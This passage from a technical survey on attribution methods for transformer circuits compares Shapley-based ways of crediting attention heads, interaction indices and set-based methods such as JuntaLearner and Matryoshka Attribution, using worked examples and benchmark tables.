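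For acd, the recursive method gives the same credits as Shapley Flow, but the two methods can differ when a component has several sources. Suppose heads A₁ and A₂ each add 1 to B's output, which goes from 0 to 2. C and D copy B, and the metric is c²d, so the total effect is 8. Shapley Flow delivers the heads' messages one at a time, in either order. The first moves B, C and D from 0 to 1, and the second moves them from 1 to 2. C gets 5 and D gets 3, the same as a Shapley value computed in two equal stages. The recursive method switches each edge between its corrupted and clean values in one step, so C and D each get 4. With more heads feeding B in equal parts, the Shapley Flow credits would approach those of integrated gradients, two thirds for C and one third for D.

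Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, compute credits for the inputs of the last model in a series, then pass those credits back through each earlier model in turn, preserving the total at each step. If component j has credit φⱼ and its output changes by Δⱼ, an input that accounts for part d of that change gets φⱼ × d/Δⱼ.

| Method | Direction | Assumption about order | acd (A, C, D) | c²d (C, D) |
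|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley Flow | From sources to output | Each message reaches the output before the next starts | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 5, 3 |
| Recursive Shapley value | From sources to output | Each component's outgoing edges switch in every order, nested within the divisions upstream | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 4, 4 |
| Propagated Shapley values | From output to sources | Each model is divided separately, with all orders of its own inputs | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 4, 4 |

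The last row assumes exact Shapley values at each step. All three methods are complete at these cuts, so completeness does not determine how to divide the effect. In a transformer, each layer runs once and sends its outputs together, so the computation itself gives no reason to prefer one order of messages.

Propagated values can also miss the effects of inputs that cancel out. Suppose B outputs a₁ − a₂, both inputs go from 0 to 1, and the metric is B's output. B doesn't change, so it gets no credit, and Chen and colleagues set the undefined ratio 0/0 to zero. Both inputs then get zero, whereas a Shapley value computed directly for the two inputs gives them 1 and −1. The backward calculation also depends on how the network groups its operations, as in the earlier example of Deep SHAP on a product of three features.

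In a linear network, the order makes no difference. Singal and Michailidis show that the recursive credit for an edge is the change arriving at its source, times the edge's weight, times the slope of the output with respect to its target. This product equals the edge's score under edge attribution patching, and one forward and one backward pass through the graph are enough to compute all the credits.

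### An alternative that adds up over all edges

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* that Shapley Flow and the recursive method are complete only at each cut and give features in the middle of the graph no credit of their own. Their DAG-SHAP method switches on the edges in every order that puts the edges into a feature before the edges out of it, and credits each edge with the change that edge causes. A feature's credit is the sum of the credits of the edges leaving it, and the credits of all features sum to the total.

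DAG-SHAP works for features that vary partly independently of the other features. Blood pressure, for example, depends on age but also differs between people of the same age, and DAG-SHAP credits blood pressure with the effect of the differences that age doesn't explain. Heads in a language model have no independent variation, because the prompt determines their outputs. In the chain, switching on the edge from A to B already changes B and the metric, so the edge from B to the output adds nothing, and A gets 1 while B gets 0. For the metric 2a + 3b, A gets all 5. Applied to a whole transformer, the method would give all the credit to the changed tokens. The credits would add up to the full effect, but they wouldn't help to divide it among heads.

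### Use on transformer circuits

Researchers have used path patching extensively on transformers, including to study the IOI circuit and induction heads. Graph-based Shapley methods have mostly been tested outside transformers. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg tested Shapley Flow on synthetic data and on causal graphs for survival and income. For linear models, it recovered both direct and indirect effects without error, while ordinary SHAP recovered only the direct ones. This confirms that the method works where the right answer is clear, but not that it divides interactions in the best way. Singal and Michailidis applied the recursive method to causal graphs, including one that traces how race and sex affect income through education, marital status and working hours.

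Chen and colleagues' tests come closer to network internals because their method passes credit through the layers of neural networks as well as through series of separate models. Their data included medical records, gene expression, images and loan applications. They report that the method was about ten times faster than alternatives that treat the whole series as a black box. The tests evaluate only the credits for input features, so they don't show whether the credits for intermediate components match the results of patching.

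Saurez and colleagues use a more limited form of propagation on transformer circuits. To score the edge between an earlier component and a later head, they multiply the head's total importance by the Shapley weights of its query, key and value channels, and by the earlier component's share of each channel. The Shapley calculation covers only the three channels of one head, so the scores don't account for every order in which the components of a circuit could change.

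Shapley Flow would be hard to run on a complete model because each pass follows every path from source to output, and GPT-2 small has about 10¹⁷ paths. Treating each attention layer as one component reduces this to 2²⁴, or about 17 million, but then individual heads no longer receive separate credits. The method is more realistic for a small circuit that someone has already traced, provided that the graph also includes the MLPs and residual connections that carry the rest of the effect.

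## Crediting interactions and sets of components

A researcher can report an interaction separately instead of reducing the joint effect to one number per component. Two heads would then get three numbers, one for each head and one for the pair. Alternatively, they can measure whole sets of components and then work out which members matter.

### Pair terms depend on the reference point

For a + 2b + 4ab, the terms for A, B and the pair are 1, 2 and +4 when measured from the corrupted run, but 5, 6 and −4 when measured from the clean run. With three heads, the starting point can determine whether a pair seems to interact. If the metric is abc and all three heads go from 0 to 1, every pair term is 0 when measured from the corrupted run, because the third head is still off, but −1 when measured from the clean run.

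One way to avoid choosing a run is to average over many reference states. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, take these states from a distribution, such as the values that the heads have across a dataset. For a metric f of two heads, they define the pair's term at the values a and b as

f(a, b) − E f(a, B) − E f(A, b) + 2 E_sep f − E_joint f

Capital letters stand for values drawn from the distribution. E_joint draws both heads' values from the same example, and E_sep draws them from separate examples. The formula generalises the Wick product, which is the case where f is a plain product of variables. A's own term is E f(a, B) − E_sep f, which is how much knowing a changes the expected metric. B's term has the same form, and the three terms plus E_joint f add up to f(a, b).

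Suppose the distribution consists of the clean and corrupted runs in equal parts. For a + 2b + 4ab, the terms are then:

| State | Average | A | B | Pair | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, a = b = 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Corrupted, a = b = 0 | 3.5 | −1.5 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed, a = 1 and b = 0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | −2 | −2 | 1 |

Between the corrupted and clean runs, A's term rises by 3 and B's by 4, which are their Shapley values. The pair term measures how unusual a combination is, so it is 0 in both runs because the two heads always match in this distribution. It is nonzero only in a mixed state, where the heads don't match. Averaging removes the need to choose a reference run, but here it also hides the interaction in the two runs that patching compares.

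The same paper defines an average interaction, the generalised covariance E_joint f − E_sep f. In the example it is 3.5 − 2.5 = 1, so the average metric would fall by 1 if the heads' values came from unrelated examples. For a plain product ab, it is the ordinary covariance of a and b. With more heads, the full generalised cumulant decomposition has one term for each way of partitioning the heads into groups, so there are 5 terms for three heads and 115,975 for ten.

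In their companion post, MacLeod and colleagues suggest using such terms to monitor a deployed model. If the scores of individual components shift slightly on new data, a new interaction between components could show that the behaviour is different in kind. The paper and the post include the mathematics and sample code, but no measurements on a language model.

### Fitting higher-order interactions into pairs

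A researcher who reports only single and pair terms has to decide what to do with interactions among three or more heads. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, assign them to the largest groups in the report. If the report stops at pairs, their rule works as follows:

- A single term is the component's effect when it is switched on alone, which is its denoising effect if the rest of the model behaves the same in both runs.
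- A pair term is the mixed second difference, averaged over all orders of switching. In each order, the components that come before both members of the pair are already on.

"The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index" proves that its index is the only rule that satisfies linearity, symmetry, completeness, a version of the dummy axiom and an axiom called interaction distribution. Under interaction distribution, a pure product of components gives no credit to any smaller group of its members, unless that group has the largest size the index scores. If that size is two, a product of three heads gives a third of its value to each of its three pairs.

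*Faith-Shap* (2022) fits single and pair terms so that their sums match the measured values of all sets of components as closely as possible, with an exact match required for the empty set and the full set. Only one rule of this kind satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and completeness. With single terms alone, that rule gives the Shapley values. The paper calls the interaction distribution axiom less intuitive than asking for a good fit.

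The older Shapley interaction index does without completeness. It instead satisfies a recursive axiom, under which a pair's term is A's Shapley value with B always on minus A's Shapley value with B always off. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) compares the axioms of all three rules. For the metric abc, with every head going from 0 to 1, the rules give:

| Rule | Each single term | Each pair term | Sum of all six |
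|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

The metric is 0 whenever one or two heads are on. The Shapley-Taylor terms predict 0 for one head and 1/3 for two, while the Faith-Shap terms predict −1/6 and 1/6. Faith-Shap's total squared error over these six states is half as large, but its terms for single heads are negative even though no head ever lowers the metric, so the Shapley-Taylor terms are easier to interpret one by one.

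Faith-Shap gives the same approximation from either starting run because its fit weights a set and its complement equally, although the terms that express the approximation change. Shapley-Taylor's approximation depends on the starting run. When it starts from the clean run, its terms for abc predict 0 with two heads on and −1/3 with one.

Dhamdhere and colleagues use a majority vote as an example to criticise the older index. Suppose the metric is 1 when at least two of three heads are on and 0 otherwise. Any two heads have a mixed second difference of +1 when the third is off and −1 when it is on. The older index averages these to 0, which suggests that no pair interacts, while Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3.

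Pair terms can show effects that scores for single inputs would obscure. In a sentiment classifier, Dhamdhere and colleagues measured an interaction between two words in "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed" equal to 78% of the total change, which they explain as negation. To save computation, they first selected influential words with integrated gradients and examined only pairs of those. This shortcut can miss the pairs that matter most. In the XOR gate a + b − 2ab, both heads have zero credit, so neither would be selected, although their pair term is −2.

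### Pairs of features in attention

Attention has a step where pair credit is exact. Before softmax turns attention scores into weights, a head's score for a pair of positions is xᵀWy, where x is the residual stream at the position that is attending (the query side), y is the stream at the position it may attend to (the key side), and W is a fixed matrix. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use sparse autoencoders to write each stream as a sum of features plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out gives

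score = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ (uᵢᵀWvⱼ) + terms with a bias or an error

where pᵢ and qⱼ are the activations of the query-side and key-side features, and uᵢ and vⱼ are their directions. Each term belongs to one feature on each side. The terms sum to the score, and there are no interactions of higher order to distribute. The reference point is zero, meaning an inactive feature. Dividing the difference between two prompts' scores would bring back the choice of starting run.

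Graphs with frozen attention showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku copied "Sally" after "Aunt", but not why it attended to that name. The pair terms show which feature matches drive attention. When the model has read "Aunt Mary Sue" and must complete a later "Aunt Mary", two kinds of matches raise the attention score. Features for "Mary" on the query side match features for "token after Mary" on the key side, and features for the name of an aunt or uncle match each other. Terms that mix the two kinds are weak. One score per feature would not show which features matched.

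For another prompt, about whether a banana is yellow, Kamath and colleagues found heads where yellow in the query and banana in the key together raise the attention score, while red and banana lower it. A second group of heads responds the opposite way. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the query input of these heads changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The banana features have no fixed effect of their own here, because the sign of their effect depends on the colour in the query.

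The exact sum covers only the attention score before softmax. Softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores at all positions, so explaining why a head attended to one word may require the scores of the others. Kamath and colleagues also have to linearise normalisation, and rotary position embeddings, which are common, make W depend on the positions. The sum also doesn't determine how much of the final logit difference to credit to a pair of features.

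Testing the "Aunt Sally" mechanism required changing the inputs of 3 to 10% of all heads, apparently because later heads compensated. Freezing the attention patterns of the other heads cut the number of heads needed by more than half.

### Witnesses

Freezing later components can also deal with backups. In the preemption version of the rock-throwing example, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's arrives, so the bottle would have broken even without her throw. Work on actual causality, the study of what caused a particular event, holds fixed something that really happened, in this case that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If this fact, called a witness, is held fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives.

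Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, apply this idea to patching. They noise a set M of components, pin a set W of later components to their clean outputs, let everything else recompute, and measure how far the metric falls. One rarely knows which components to pin, so they average over random choices of M and W and call the result a witness-integrated set effect (WISE).

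Pinning a component can change how credit is split. Suppose the metric is 4(a + b), where a and b are the outputs of heads A and B. A outputs 1 in the clean run, and B, a later head, outputs 1 only if A's output is missing. Both output 0 when patched with corrupted values. As with the earlier redundant pair, noising either head alone leaves the metric at 4, but noising both lowers it to 0, so the Shapley value assigns 2 to each. Pinning B at its clean output of 0 gives A an effect of 4 and B an effect of 0.

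Pinning doesn't help if both heads are active in the clean run and either one is enough to keep the metric at 4, because B stays pinned at 1 when A is noised. The heads' effect appears only when a set containing both is noised, which is a reason to vary the sets as well as the witnesses.

In the IOI circuit, the backup name movers have a noising score of 0.74 and the primary name movers 0.14. With witnesses included, the primary name movers score 1.16 and the backups 0.60. This fits the labels that Wang and colleagues gave the heads, although some of the heads labeled backups don't behave like backups.

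### JuntaLearner

Estimating WISE by random sampling takes many runs per component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore built JuntaLearner, which learns which sets are worth testing:

1. Give every head an inclusion logit, starting at zero.
2. Draw several sets of k heads by adding random noise to the logits and taking the k largest.
3. For each set, randomly choose a fixed fraction of the later heads as witnesses. The fraction can be zero.
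4. Noise the set on a batch of prompt pairs, with the witnesses pinned, and measure the drop in the logit difference.
5. Use gradients to make sets with large drops more likely. Choosing a head is all or nothing, so the gradient comes from a smooth approximation of the choice.
6. Reduce k once the top of the ranking stops changing or the steps for that size run out.

For GPT-2 small, the default set sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1. A large set can include a head and its backups, and smaller sets then help separate them. The optimiser rescales each logit's updates, which removes most information about effect size, so the final ranking uses the recorded gradients. JuntaLearner scales each step's gradients to a similar total size, caps a head's contribution at three times its typical value, and adds up the results.

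Matryoshka Attribution, the method of Arora and colleagues that led the MIB leaderboard, trains in the opposite direction, keeping a set of components and patching the others. Each step draws a random budget k and gives component i a weight σ(sᵢ + c), where sᵢ is its score, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and c makes the weights sum to k. The component's output becomes a blend of its own value and the value from the other prompt, in proportion to the weight. The method then adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. Since k varies during training, one run yields a ranking for circuits of every size.

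### Measuring the resulting circuits

Let C be a circuit made of the highest-ranked heads and N the set of all candidate heads. *Slaying the Hydra* scores circuits in several ways:

- **Faithfulness** is [Y(N∖C) − Y(N)] / [Y(∅) − Y(N)], the share of the effect that survives when only the circuit stays clean.
- **Kill** is [Y(∅) − Y(C)] / [Y(∅) − Y(N)], the share of the effect that disappears when only the circuit is noised.
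- **Net** is kill, capped at 1, minus the average damage that noising the same heads does to other tasks.
- **The circuit recognition score** averages one of these measures over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, with values above 1 counted as 1. Small circuits therefore count for more.

Kill equals faithfulness if the circuit and the remaining heads don't interact. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, the earlier paper that measured INT, the knockouts for the 26-head IOI circuit give a kill of 4.75/3.68 = 1.29 and a faithfulness of (3.68 − 1.44)/3.68 = 0.61. The difference, 0.68, is the size of the interaction between the circuit and the other heads as a share of the total effect. A circuit can therefore be highly necessary without being close to sufficient.

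The table shows mean recognition scores over three models (GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B) and five tasks. For single-head patching and EAP-IG, it shows the versions that rank heads by signed score, which did better than ranking by size alone.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Single-head patching | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
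| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

JuntaLearner clearly beats EAP-IG, but its lead over ordinary single effects is at most 0.01. Choosing the best setting for each task and measure raises its scores to 0.67, 0.61 and 0.54, but this favours JuntaLearner because the researchers chose the settings using the same scores they report. Its clearer advantage over single-head patching is speed on large models. On Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head, though JuntaLearner was slower than patching on the smaller models.

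None of the default settings pins any witnesses, so the table does not show whether pinning helps. In the researchers' statistical model of their training runs, pinning all eligible witnesses lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3, it improved net but lowered kill and faithfulness. Starting with larger sets and shrinking them was better than training on single heads throughout, for every model and measure. The evidence for scoring sets is therefore stronger than the evidence for pinning witnesses, despite the IOI reversal.

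Each method does best on the measure closest to its training objective. Matryoshka Attribution had higher faithfulness than the JuntaLearner defaults in 8 of the 15 combinations, but lower kill in 12 and lower net in 13. On MIB's public test set, Matryoshka Attribution again had the larger area under the faithfulness curve. Most of that lead came from circuits whose logit difference exceeded the full model's, and JuntaLearner came much closer to matching the full model.

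How a curve is summarised can also change which ranking scores higher. For subject-verb agreement in Qwen3, one ranking restored the behaviour with very small circuits, while another had no effect until the circuit included about 1% of the heads, and then overshot. The second ranking had the larger area under the curve (1.01 against 0.94), but the first had the higher recognition score (0.76 against 0.59).

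### Which sharing axioms survive

The simplest way to score component i from set measurements is to take, for each set size, the average effect of the sets that contain i and subtract the average effect of the sets that don't. This comes close to the Shapley value. *Slaying the Hydra* uses this difference for its sampled version of WISE and notes that a component with no causal role may get a nonzero score.

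Suppose we add a third head C, which does nothing, to the example a + 2b + 4ab. Noising one head at a time gives effects of 5 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C. Noising two at a time gives 7 for A and B, 5 for A and C, and 6 for B and C.

| Head | Contrast, sets of one | Contrast, sets of two | Average | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 − 3 = 2 | 6 − 6 = 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 | 6.5 − 5 = 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
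| C | 0 − 5.5 = −5.5 | 5.5 − 7 = −1.5 | −3.5 | 0 |

C gets −3.5 because it takes the place of a useful head in every set it joins. The scores still contain the Shapley values. If every size from 1 to n − 1 counts equally and the averages are exact, then

score of i = n/(n − 1) × (φᵢ − average φ)

where φᵢ is the Shapley value. The ranking is therefore the Shapley ranking. Multiplying each score by (n − 1)/n and adding 1/n of the joint effect restores completeness and the zero for C. Pinning witnesses changes the effect measured for each set, but the formula still holds for the new effects. If all the later heads are pinned, the scores come from the game in which later heads are clamped. Using only some set sizes breaks the equality.

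JuntaLearner satisfies fewer of the axioms. Its training concentrates on promising sets, so the weights of the average depend on the metric. Scaling and capping the gradients also breaks additivity, so doubling the metric barely changes the scores. The method also fails completeness and the dummy axiom. Two interchangeable heads should get the same score on average over random seeds, but either can score higher in a single run.

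The first update in Matryoshka Attribution is also close to the theory. For parallel components, Arora and colleagues show that the expected update is proportional to each component's credit under a weighted form of integrated gradients, minus the average credit. In a + 2b + 4ab, subtracting the average turns the credits of 3 and 4 into −0.5 and +0.5. Under plain gradient descent, the scores sum to zero after every update, whatever the joint effect. After the first update, the components have different weights, so later updates no longer correspond to a straight path.

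Arora and colleagues argue that Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't apply to their scores because these are neither complete nor linear. But a score that doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions can still be uninformative. Arora and colleagues' better argument is that their method directly optimises the task on which it will be judged, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. This supports using the scores to choose a circuit, but not to divide an effect among components.

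### Diagnostic or ingredient

The two papers on interactions, both led by Vaidyanathan, use them differently. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* keeps them separate as a diagnostic. A large INT indicates that a head's effect depends on the prompt, and large pair terms indicate that ranking heads one at a time may miss part of a mechanism. The paper compares this with a medical study in which alcohol appeared to cause infection with the bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and prevent it in older people. An average over all ages would hide this difference. The approach works best when groups of heads have distinct roles, as in the IOI circuit. If many heads share the same functions, each interaction term mixes several relationships and is hard to interpret.

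*Slaying the Hydra* averages interactions into a score. This makes sense for choosing a small circuit in a model with a thousand heads, which has half a million pair terms, too many to inspect. But the score no longer shows under which conditions a component helps or harms. Noising negative name mover 10.7 raises the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model, but lowers it by 0.27 once the name movers are ablated. Averaging the two effects gives −0.49, which doesn't match the head's effect in either condition. The pair term, +1.52, is the change in the head's effect between the two conditions.
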